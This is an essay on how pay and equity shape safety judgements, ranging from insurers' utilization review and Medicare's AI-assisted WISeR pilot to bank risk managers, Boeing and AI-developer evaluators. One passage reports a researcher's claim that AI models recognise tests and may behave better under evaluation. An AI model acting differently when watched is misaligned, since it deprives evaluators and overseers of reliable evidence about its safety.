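Interviews can cover companies that have not recently had a disaster. In *Paying Bonuses for Safety*, Maslen and Hopkins (2014) used interviews and documents from oil, gas, chemical and mining companies to study how people respond to incentives. They encountered discomfort with the idea that money might influence safety decisions. Managers may see no need to pay anyone for safety because they consider it a fundamental value. Maslen and Hopkins nevertheless concluded that financial incentives influence priorities and behaviour. They argue that bonuses work partly because people want approval, a sense of belonging and recognition for a valuable contribution.

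The appraisal behind a bonus is usually a private conversation between an employee and a supervisor about the past six or twelve months. The supervisor tends to form an overall judgement instead of checking results against the written agreement. An employee may therefore care a great deal about the conversation even if little money depends on it. Adding a safety target to the agreement may have little effect if the supervisor still values speed most.

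Some companies also have a financial "gate", which can block annual bonuses when financial results are poor. Staff there could meet every safety target and still receive no bonus because profits were too low. They might reasonably conclude that profit matters more to the company than safety, whatever weight safety has in the bonus formula.

A former BP vice-president testified that the pressure to cut costs in 2008 and 2009 was "incredible", and that he saved hundreds of millions of dollars while increasing production. He also told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that he had tried to stop managers from putting pressure on the supervisors at the wells. Even if both statements are true, the supervisors could still have learned what BP valued from their own appraisals.

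Like inquiries, interviews cannot show how the same managers would have behaved without a bonus. Even a manager who notices that her priorities have changed may not know whether the money, the targets or the appraisal changed them.

Staff at the energy company in Chadwick-Jones's study doubted that their bonus affected safety, perhaps because it depended on company-wide figures, whereas a manager like Guide had considerable control over the cost of a well. A company that pays everyone for its overall safety record, and individual managers for their own savings, may therefore encourage saving money much more strongly than safety.

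## Disclaimers, bans and pay rules

An employer that saves money through its staff's decisions can assure outsiders that the staff gain nothing by it. American health insurers routinely give this assurance about the doctors and nurses they employ in utilization management, who decide whether a proposed treatment qualifies for coverage. Each denial saves the insurer money.

### What insurers promise about their reviewers

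Banner Medicare Advantage's *Affirmation Statement* is typical. It says that reviewers consider only whether care is appropriate and covered. It also says that the company does not "specifically reward" anyone for issuing denials, and that its financial incentives for reviewers do not encourage decisions that lead to too little care.

Other insurers use nearly the same words because they follow the same standard. The National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), a private body that accredits health plans, covers the subject in its fourth standard on utilization management. Kern Health Systems' *Separation of Medical Decision Making and Financial Concerns* (2026) cites Element F of that standard and commits the plan to send the statement every year to its members, its doctors and the employees who make these decisions. Two older policies, Network Health's *Incentives for Utilization Decisions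 Desk Procedure* and Blue Shield Promise's *Affirmation Statement on Incentives* (2006), make much the same promise but cite Element G. The letters probably differ because NCQA has since relabelled its list.

The word "specifically" means an insurer could truthfully make the promise and still give its reviewers a share of company profit. Suppose 50 reviewers each handle 2,000 requests a year, worth $5,000 on average, and the insurer divides a tenth of its profit equally among 1,000 staff. A reviewer who denies 15% of requests instead of 10% saves the company $500,000 and adds $50 to her bonus. If all 50 do the same, each receives an extra $2,500. The reviewers as a group therefore earn more by denying more, even though the company has not specifically rewarded any denial.

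The promise about too little care may not rule this out, because an insurer can reply that the extra denials are appropriate, and the insurer makes the first judgement of what is appropriate. Kern's policy has a similar weakness. It rules out "direct or indirect" incentives, but only those to make "inappropriate" decisions.

Some insurers promise more. Aetna Better Health of Illinois' *Incentives statement* drops the word "specifically" and extends the promise to outside companies that review requests on its behalf. Network Health says it does not reward reviewers or their managers "in any way" for denials. Heritage Provider Network's *Affirmation of non-incentives for utilization management decision making* (2020) rules out direct and indirect incentives to approve or deny payment. Community Care's *Prohibiting Financial Incentives for Utilization Management* has the broadest wording. It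 says the company offers no financial incentives to these decision-makers at any level, which, taken literally, excludes a profit share.

A reviewer on a flat salary may still hope for promotion. Network Health and Blue Shield Promise therefore also state that they do not hire, promote or dismiss people based on how likely they seem to support denials, and Anthem's *How we make coverage decisions for care and hospital stays* has a similar clause. Such a promise is hard to check, because a manager who values low spending can praise a reviewer's "sound judgement" without mentioning denials, and a reviewer who is not promoted will seldom know why.

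Kern also makes its reviewers sign a statement each year that they base their decisions only on whether care is appropriate. The statement may remind them of their duty, but a reviewer with a self-serving bias could sign it in good faith. Like the advisers in the company-sale experiment, reviewers may be biased even on flat pay.

These statements are evidence of policy, but they don't show whether reviewers under the stricter wording deny less care. Aetna comes closer to a real check because it says it monitors for both too much and too little care and intervenes when it finds either. A contract is stronger than a newsletter because the other party can enforce it. One sample clause in Law Insider's *Utilization Management Incentives Clause Samples* forbids pay structured to encourage the denial of medically necessary services, and it covers companies as well as individuals.

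### Admitting the conflict

An organisation can instead disclose the incentive and let people make allowances for it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether people can make those allowances. Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely.

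Advisers who earned more when the participant's estimate was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the estimate was high suggested about $20 if the participant did not know about the incentive, and about $24 if the participant did. Participants who knew about the incentive discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their estimates were less accurate.

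Cain and colleagues gave two reasons why disclosure might make advice worse. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say, and they may feel freer to pursue their own interest once they have given fair warning. The same three researchers found the effect again in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that when advisers disclosed a conflict of interest, people trusted their advice less but felt more obliged to follow it, because refusing would imply that they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when someone else made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. A junior engineer whose supervisor admits to having a bonus for finishing on time may find it harder to object to a restart.

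Other experiments are more encouraging. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose a conflict tended to avoid it and gave better advice. Disclosure therefore seems most useful where staff can refuse the incentive. Reviewers and shift supervisors usually cannot, because their employer sets the pay scheme. A patient who learns of a reviewer's bonus cannot choose a different reviewer either.

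### What the law forbids

Some legislatures have banned financial incentives for denying care. Minnesota's *Prohibition of Inappropriate Incentives* (2017), a rule that dates from 1992, bars anyone who reviews requests for care from receiving a financial incentive based on the number of denials they make. Review companies may still set "medically appropriate performance standards".

The ban clearly applies to a reviewer who earns $20 per denial. It is much less clear whether the ban applies to a bonus based on the total cost of the care she approves or on her whole department's number of denials, because neither is tied to her own number of denials.

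The law also exempts incentives that insurers agree with doctors and hospitals. An insurer may pay a medical practice a fixed sum per patient, which rewards a doctor for withholding care, as it did the students in Bonn. The doctor may gain much more per decision than the reviewer would have. The exemption is practical because every way of paying doctors creates some incentive, and banning fixed payments would push insurers towards fees that reward unnecessary treatment.

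Federal law goes further for hospitals. Under a 1986 statute, a hospital that knowingly paid a doctor to reduce or limit services to Medicare patients faced a civil penalty of up to $2,000 per patient, and the doctor who accepted the money was liable too. In 1999 the health department's inspector general interpreted the statute to cover even cuts to unnecessary care. A hospital therefore risked a penalty if it paid a surgeon to skip a useless test, which is why the New Jersey bonus experiment required a waiver.

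In 2015 Congress limited the penalty to payments for reducing medically necessary services. This gave hospitals more freedom to reward real savings, but made the law harder to enforce. An inspector who finds a payment for shorter hospital stays must now also show that the patients needed the extra days, and doctors often disagree about that. The older rule was crude, but inspectors could use it to stop a bonus before anyone was hurt, without having to prove medical need.

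The US Supreme Court considered a doctor's incentive of this kind in *Pegram v. Herdrich* (2000). Cynthia Herdrich belonged to a health maintenance organisation, which provides its members' care for a fixed fee. Its doctors owned it and shared its profit at the end of the year. One of them, Lori Pegram, found an inflamed mass in Herdrich's abdomen and had her wait eight days for an ultrasound at a facility the organisation ran more than 50 miles away. Herdrich's appendix burst while she waited. She won $35,000 for malpractice, and argued separately that the profit share breached the organisation's duty under federal law to act in its members' interest.

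The court unanimously rejected this second claim. It reasoned that every such organisation has to ration care, that judges had no good way to separate acceptable incentives from unacceptable ones, and that Congress should make that distinction. Patients could still sue over bad treatment. The court did not decide whether the profit share had affected Pegram, who may have considered the wait medically reasonable.

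### Contractors who earn a share of denied care

Medicare is running a pilot programme in which contractors earn money by denying treatment requests. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began the six-year Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in six states in January 2026. Doctors there must either ask permission before giving certain treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain, or have their claims reviewed before Medicare pays them. The contractors, six private companies, use AI to help assess the requests.

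Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, which are among the 13 treatments the pilot covers, had risen by nearly 700% in two years, according to the inspector general's warning quoted in CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*. But prior approval may not be the best remedy for this growth. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* attributes it largely to higher prices, which a company that can only approve or deny requests does not control.

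Under its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS pays a company for each denial that stands and nothing for an approval. To calculate the payment, CMS takes Medicare's average spending on that treatment in the region, applies a discount and a payment rate, and adjusts the result for the company's quality score. The companies can keep up to 25% of the savings from each denial, according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that opposes the pilot. The article also reports that CMS's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

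CMS has tried to limit that incentive. A licensed clinician must confirm every denial. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and the company pays for each new review but receives at most one payment per patient for each treatment. If an appeal overturns a denial, CMS withholds the payment or takes it back. CMS also audits decisions and can reduce a company's payments, order it to correct its methods or remove it from the pilot.

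The quality adjustment is weaker than it sounds. EFF, a digital rights group that sued CMS for records of the pilot, found that a low score reduces payments by only 5% to 10%. Suppose a company earns $1 million from 5,000 denials that stand, or $200 each. If it denies enough valid requests to lower its score and lose 10%, it earns $180 per denial. About 560 more denials would make up the loss, and any beyond that would be profit. Expulsion would cost the company far more, so the threat of expulsion is probably the stronger safeguard, provided the company believes CMS would carry it out.

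Taking back a company's payment for a denial works only when somebody contests the denial. Even then, the company loses little, and the delay may seriously harm the patient. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes Michael Edgerly, a veteran in Washington state who could not walk because of back pain. A contractor denied his steroid injection after three weeks, and getting it approved took another four. Under CMS's rules, the contractor should have earned nothing from that denial, but Edgerly still waited seven weeks for approval.

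The clinician's review has limits too. None of the safeguards CMS lists governs how a company pays its clinicians or how many cases they must decide in an hour. A reviewer may be on a flat salary, as Minnesota's rule would allow, while her employer earns money from each denial she confirms. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* also said that busy clinicians tend to defer to the AI's recommendation.

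Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country, before the launch and in the six months after it. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to other states, and the other targeted treatments by 19.5%. Treatments not yet subject to approval did not change significantly, according to TechTarget, so the pilot probably caused the fall. Neprash said that they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

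The fall also doesn't show that the payment terms matter. Doctors may have stopped asking because of the paperwork, and a contractor on a flat fee might have denied just as many requests. The companies have behaved very differently under the same terms. EFF's records show that Virtix denied more requests than it approved in the first three months. Innovaccer, the contractor for Ohio, told CMS before the launch that it would approve everything automatically until it had finished its software. It gave up income from denials because it was not ready to review the requests.

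Delays have been a problem whatever the cause. Companies are supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request went unanswered for 83 days. Within three months, CMS had asked at least four of the six companies for information or corrective action, TechTarget reports. It later reprimanded one of them, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*. These actions are some evidence of active oversight, though they came after patients had waited.

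According to the Congressional Research Service, CMS chose the states so that it could compare each with others in the same claims-processing region. This should avoid the main flaw in the first evaluation of the New Jersey bonus. To isolate the incentive's effect, CMS would also need to pay some contractors a flat fee per request and compare how many denials independent doctors considered wrong under each payment method.

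The pilot may not last long enough for that. In June a House committee voted to cut off its funding, according to National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026). Senate Democrats tried and failed to end it, and CMS still plans to expand it. A planning document that EFF obtained lists cancer treatment and air ambulances as possible additions. A wrongful denial or a delay of a few days would be far more dangerous for these than for most treatments now covered.

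### Separate pay for the people who check

After the 2008 financial crisis, banking regulators accepted that traders would earn bonuses but tried to keep those bonuses from influencing the people who limit traders' risks. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators and central banks, published principles in 2009 under which staff in control functions should have enough authority to do their job, and their pay should not depend on the business they oversee.

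Under EU law, banks must base any bonuses for risk managers and compliance officers on the objectives of their own function, regardless of how much the trading desk earns. The European Banking Authority's guidelines add that most of these employees' pay should be fixed. The EU's code of practice for AI developers includes a similar idea.

The separation is incomplete, because EU banks must generally pay at least half of a senior employee's bonus in shares or similar instruments. This includes the heads of control functions, so their pay still depends on the bank as a whole. Suppose a head of risk holds shares worth €500,000 and has to decide whether to stop a profitable but dangerous line of trading. If stopping it would lower the share price by 4%, she would lose €20,000. But she would also lose money if a disaster destroyed the bank's value, so being paid in shares may still make her more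 cautious than a cash bonus for this year's profit would.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored large American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score included whether the chief risk officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and a lower risk of extreme losses.

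This supports giving risk managers status, but it is weaker evidence for the rules on how to pay them. The index treats high pay as a sign of influence but does not distinguish between salary, bonuses and shares. Banks may also appoint powerful risk officers because they are already cautious, in which case a reckless bank would gain less by copying them.

The pollution audits in Gujarat provide better evidence of cause and effect, although the reform combined separate pay with other changes. A bank's risk manager also still works for the bank, whereas the Gujarat auditors no longer depended on the plants for their next job.

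### Making staff wait for the reward

Regulators have also changed when bankers receive their bonuses. For senior staff and others who take significant risks, the Financial Stability Board's 2009 standards call for banks to defer 40% to 60% of variable pay for at least three years. The bank can cancel the unpaid part if losses emerge.

Deferring pay helps more when mistakes come to light quickly, so it suits loans much better than rare explosions. Suppose a bad decision has a 10% chance of surfacing each year. A four-year deferral would cover about 34% of such decisions (1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup>), and a seven-year deferral about 52%. For a chemical plant with an accident risk of 1 in 250 a year, even a seven-year deferral would cover fewer than 3% of bad decisions.

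Delaying bonuses reduced the Indian loan officers' effort. An employee also has a reason to hide an old mistake if its discovery would mean losing an unpaid bonus. A clawback that applied only to concealed mistakes would remove that reason, but the employer would have to prove what the employee knew.

Britain used to have some of the longest deferrals in the world. In October 2025 its regulators cut the period for senior bankers to four years, roughly half what it had been, and allowed banks to begin paying part of the deferred bonus after one year instead of three. They wanted to help British banks compete with foreign ones for staff. By the arithmetic above, the four-year period would miss about a third of the slow mistakes that a seven-year deferral would have caught. That loss may be acceptable if most serious mistakes surface early, or if the longer wait had made bankers treat deferred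 pay as nearly worthless.

### Giving safety more weight after an accident

After a disaster, companies often keep their bonuses but change the criteria for earning them, as BP did for one quarter after the Gulf of Mexico spill. Boeing made a more lasting change in 2024, after a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 in flight. For managers and other non-union staff in its commercial aircraft business, it cut the share of the annual bonus based on financial results from 75% to 40% and based the other 60% on safety and quality.

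Under the new weights, staff lose less money by being cautious, but they may still lose some. Suppose a Boeing manager who can earn a bonus of $10,000 is considering a day's delay to inspect some doubtful rivets. The delay would cost her 2% of the financial part of her bonus, which is $150 under the old weights and $80 under the new ones. If the inspection also earns her 1% of the safety part, she gains $25 under the old weights and $60 under the new ones. Her net loss is then $125 under the old weights and $20 under the new ones.

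But she still loses $80 if the safety score does not count the inspection at all. The injury rate in the Texas City refinery's bonus plan had the same flaw.

The choice of quality measure could discourage staff from reporting faults. If a quality score counts the hours staff spend correcting faults, a mechanic who points out a badly drilled hole lowers the score for everyone. A score that counted faults found by the next team or by the customer would reward her for speaking up early, but the factory would have to wait months for some of the results.

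It will be hard to tell whether Boeing's new bonus works, because a fall in defects could have other causes. The US aviation regulator limited 737 production and increased its inspections after the accident, and Boeing changed its chief executive and its training that year. Slower production alone would give mechanics more time to do the job properly.

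## Pay and safety decisions at AI developers

Boeing could choose which results its bonus would reward. AI developers have less control because they pay much of their staff's compensation in shares, which reward anything that investors value, including both rapid growth and avoiding a disaster. Many of these shareholders are risk evaluators, who judge whether a model is safe to train, use or release.

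### What staff decide

Before releasing a powerful model, a developer usually tests whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems. Staff choose the tasks, how much effort to put into getting the model to complete them, and what result counts as dangerous. Suppose a company treats a model as dangerous if it can complete half of a set of hacking tasks, and the model completes 45% in the first week. A second week spent on better instructions and tools might raise that to 55%. An evaluator can stop after the first week without falsifying anything, and she may sincerely believe that a second would be wasted.

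Good test results can be hard to interpret too. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that models know when they are being tested and think about it. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so evaluators have to judge how much its good behaviour proves. Self-serving bias can affect this judgement more than it can affect the reading of a pressure gauge.

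Other staff look for misuse once a model is deployed. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic for such work, including one for an analyst of radiological and nuclear harms. That analyst might have to decide whether a series of questions came from a student or from someone planning an attack, and whether to alert a manager. An engineer who sees a model do something unexpected faces a similar choice between quietly fixing it as a bug and reporting it as a safety incident.

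Most safety staff at AI developers only advise. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, and a board committee can reverse it. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, left the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who signed off on reports that other staff had written.

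Advisers can still determine the outcome in practice, because executives cannot consider the result of a test that nobody ran or an incident that nobody escalated.

### How much equity they hold

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). A few very large awards can raise such an average well above what most employees receive. In December 2025, the company advertised for a head of preparedness to work on dangers such as cyberattacks, at $555,000 a year plus equity, according to *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025).

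Anthropic had to disclose more about its stock options when it prepared to sell shares to the public. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reported that, according to the company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, option holders had paper gains of $119 billion on 30 September 2026, of which about $73 billion had vested. Three months earlier the figures were $98.2 billion and $50.1 billion, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The vested share grew from 51% to 61%, so staff would forfeit a smaller share of their gains by leaving.

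The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. Dividing the gains by the headcount would not give a typical employee's holding, because former employees own some of the options and many employees also hold shares or restricted stock units, which are promises of shares. Wealth also depends heavily on when an employee joined, so an assistant hired in the first year could be richer than a senior evaluator hired in the last. Options granted up to 2023 let staff buy shares for an average of 52 cents, and those granted in 2024 for $1.30. The shares went on sale at $83 in November 2026.

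The filing does not list individual employees' holdings, but Sacra, a research firm, estimated that roughly 2,800 current and former employees could each have at least $1 million in vested equity before tax. Neither the filing nor the estimate separates safety staff from other staff.

The people who make the final decisions can hold far more equity. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, became its Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts his holding after the listing at about 239 million shares, worth nearly $20 billion at $83 each. A 1% fall in the share price would reduce its value by about $200 million. Like the other co-founders, he has pledged to give away 80% of his equity, though the filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable.

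Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, owned no shares in the company as of February 2026, according to Fore. This does not mean he would be more cautious than someone with $20 billion, who may barely notice a 1% loss. A person with no shares may still badly want his company to win.

### What a delay costs one shareholder

Suppose a risk evaluator holds $2 million in her employer's shares and is considering whether to recommend a delay. If the delay would cut the share price by 1%, it would cost her $20,000. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic was offering staff software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 in August 2026. At those salaries, $20,000 is about three weeks' pay.

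When the share price falls, most of Anthropic's options lose value at almost the same rate as shares. At the average exercise price of $2.91, a 1% fall in the share price from $83 removes about 1.04% of the holder's gain. An option to buy at $73 would lose 8.3% of its gain from the same fall. A company that grants options close to the current share price gives its newest staff a much stronger reason to dislike bad news, although an option's value can never fall below zero.

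The evaluator's advice may affect the share price far less than a delay would. If executives are 60% likely to delay and her recommendation raises that to 70%, the recommendation costs her $2,000 on average. Investors also never see most internal advice, and they may already expect some delays. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt the value of their shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

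However, an evaluator with little influence still faces the conflict. If her advice makes only a tenth of the difference, she loses a tenth as much money but also prevents only a tenth as much harm, so the balance between them stays the same. But to object, she still has to argue with colleagues who want to launch, and perhaps annoy her manager, even if everyone then ignores her. She may keep quiet for that reason alone.

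Shares also give an employee a reason to be careful. Suppose a serious accident would cut the share price by 30%, and a delay that would cut it by 1% would prevent the accident. The delay is worth it to shareholders if the chance of an accident is above about 3.3% (1 ÷ 30), whether the employee holds $2,000 or $2 million in shares. Shareholders bear only the part of the harm that affects the share price, so a threshold that might be sensible for a software fault that annoys customers is far too high for an accident that could kill thousands of people.

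The arithmetic also assumes that she thinks about one decision at a time. In April 2026 Anthropic arranged for some shareholders, including current and former employees, to sell shares at $25.91 each. Shares worth $2 million at the listing price were worth about $620,000 at that price. Someone whose savings have tripled in seven months may want to believe that the company is well run, without working out what a delay would cost her. Bénabou modelled this kind of shared hope in his work on groupthink, but nobody has measured it at Anthropic.

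### Limits on selling

Staff can reduce their stake by selling, but Anthropic restricts when they may do so. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. If the price stayed at $83, the evaluator could sell $900,000 of her $2 million stake in those two rounds. A 1% fall in the price would then cost her $11,000 instead of $20,000.

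After that, most employees must sell shares through preset plans that fix the number, price and date in advance, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. American rules require at least 30 days between setting up such a plan and the first sale, and Anthropic requires 60 for many of its staff. Companies usually impose such plans only on senior managers.

The plans exist mainly to prevent insider trading, but they could affect safety decisions in two ways. An evaluator who discovers something alarming cannot quickly sell her shares, which is what half of the option holders in Scheetz and colleagues' experiment said they would do after discovering a fraud. She would therefore still own most of her shares when deciding whether to speak up, and would have more to lose by doing so. But executives can share sensitive information more freely with staff who cannot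 trade on it, which could help evaluators because they need to know what the company plans to release and when.

### Losing the job or the shares

A 1% fall in the share price is a small loss compared with losing equity outright. Suppose the evaluator also has another $1 million in unvested shares. If she thinks pressing her objections carries a 3% risk of dismissal, her expected loss is $30,000 in unvested shares alone, more than she would lose from the fall in price. Her unvested shares therefore give her a financial reason to please her managers as well as to protect the company's value.

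OpenAI once put vested equity at risk too. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Someone with $2 million in vested equity could then have lost all of it by criticising the company, a hundred times the loss from a 1% fall in price. Altman apologised and said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within about a week OpenAI told former employees that it would not take back theirs, and released most of them from the promise.

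Unlike ordinary share ownership, the terms directly penalized staff for speaking, and they applied just when staff had become free to describe what they had seen. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, still refused to sign, although he believed it would cost him equity that made up most of his family's wealth. No one can know how many of the people who signed would otherwise have spoken.

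Coxon gave up his equity at Anthropic by leaving after four months, because staff there have to stay for six before any of their stock vests. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. When he announced his resignation on X, he wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He is unlikely to have left for money, since he was two months away from a large payment, although he still holds equity in OpenAI, where he used to work.

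His case is weak evidence that equity distorts decisions inside Anthropic, because he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried that pressure to race might later lead it to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. His case does show that equity does not keep everyone from leaving. Mills contrasts him with researchers who resigned over safety after years in their jobs, and presumably after their stock had vested. If worried staff tend to wait for a vesting date, the company keeps their expertise longer, but the public hears their warnings later. If the most worried people leave, the staff who judge the next model will be less worried on average, even if nobody's opinion has changed.

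OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 is harder to interpret. According to the Associated Press, the company said that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had committed a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, but said that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

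The public accounts do not settle the disagreement, which is not about pay. Staff who believe OpenAI's account have learned to follow its rules on information, while those who believe the researchers' may conclude that they could lose their jobs and any unvested shares for being frank with an outside evaluator. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement on safety.

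### Interviews, trustees and rules

Anthropic tries to hire people who would accept a financial loss for safety. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Interviewers receive suggested questions but no fixed script, so other applicants remember a more general question about safety and revenue. Two former employees said the question was not always part of the process, though posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, suggest interviewers were using it by 2025. Chief executive Dario Amodei has reportedly questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

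The question may discourage some people who care mostly about money. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had admitted they would be unhappy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer did not seem to like the answer. Other candidates can learn from that post what to say instead. Some also pay thousands of dollars for coaching before interviews at AI companies. Even a sincere answer may not predict what a candidate will think once they own the shares and have $2 million at stake.

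Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members should have no financial reason to favour growth. Anthropic states that the trustees hold no equity, take no share of the profits and are paid only for their time and service. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trustees chose one of five directors at first and would later choose a majority. They now have the power to elect that majority. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, they can also remove the directors they elect, but they cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves.

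Not everyone below the trustees is as independent as they are. Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, has 9,410 shares through restricted stock units, worth about $780,000 at the listing price. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell as the members of the board's safety and risk committee. Financial Express lists a proposed $3 million share purchase connected with Liddell. The trust's rule does not cover the pay of the evaluators, who work below the board. The trustees may be well placed to judge a dispute between safety and profit, but they will hear of it only if someone with shares raises it.

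Developers can sign the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Measure 8.3 of the code commits signatories to promoting a healthy risk culture and lists examples of what would indicate one. In one example, staff who assess and reduce serious risks have enough independence, and their incentives discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment.

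Measure 8.3 is much vaguer than the EU's rules on bonuses for bank risk managers. It does not mention shares, limit variable pay or specify who should approve an evaluator's bonus. A developer could plausibly argue that shares that take four years to vest already encourage staff to think long term, while a regulator could plausibly reply that the shares reward staff for judging the company's models to be safe.

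Reuters reported that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House accord that developers signed in September 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, but as of early December it was not known whether they would cover pay. If the developers choose and pay their own auditors, they could recreate the problem that Duflo and colleagues found among Gujarat's pollution auditors.

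### Accepting a cost, or avoiding one

Many people with a financial interest in AI's growth have publicly asked for it to slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter suggests that owning shares does not reliably keep employees from speaking out.

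The letter is less informative about decisions inside a company, because a person who signs with a thousand others runs little risk of dismissal. The letter also asked for an international effort, which might slow every developer at once and so need not hurt one company's shares more than another's. An evaluator who recommends delaying her own employer's model has far fewer allies, and competitors may benefit from the delay.

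*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger replied under his own name while still employed there, about two months before the company listed its shares. So at least one senior safety researcher there felt able to say something that could have worried investors, though a junior analyst might not feel as secure.

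Anthropic's behaviour after the listing is also evidence that a financial interest in the share price does not always outweigh safety. On 30 November 2026, less than a month after the shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Staff had been able to sell at most a tenth of their holdings on the first day, so most of their equity was still exposed to any fall in the price.

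However, the delay may have set them back very little. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, perhaps partly because smaller-scale research was continuing. Visible caution can also attract customers. Axios notes that Anthropic's app topped American app store charts after the company refused the US military unrestricted use of its technology and lost government contracts, so it is unclear whether the refusal reduced revenue overall. Because executives announced the training delay, it reveals little about whether evaluators had felt free to recommend one.

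Events at OpenAI in November 2023 suggest the opposite. The board dismissed Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him, and the company's valuation of more than $80 billion seemed likely to collapse. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that he returned five days later after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and the company's staff, who held valuable equity. Of the three directors who had dismissed him and were still on the board, two resigned.

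The staff may also have acted because they admired Altman, distrusted a board that explained itself badly or wanted to save projects they had worked on for years. The board had not presented the dismissal as a decision about a particular model's safety either. But the episode shows how small stakes can add up. One evaluator's advice might change the share price by a hundredth of a percent, but hundreds of employees can overturn a board's decision by threatening to leave together. A safeguard that relies on directors who own no shares may fail if almost everyone who would have to carry out their decision owns shares.

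### The missing study

No published study appears to test directly whether equity changes safety judgements at an AI developer. The nearest evidence comes from the Indian loan officers' risk ratings and the research on stock options and whistleblowing. Equity could affect an evaluator's judgement much less than fees affect a loan officer's, because the fee rises with each approval while the value of her shares depends on everything the company does. The effect could also be larger, because she has far more money at stake.

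Comparing evaluators with large and small equity holdings would not settle whether those holdings affect their safety judgments. Evaluators with large holdings mostly joined early, so they also have more experience, more senior jobs and perhaps closer friendships with the founders. If they judged models to be safer, any of these differences could be the reason.

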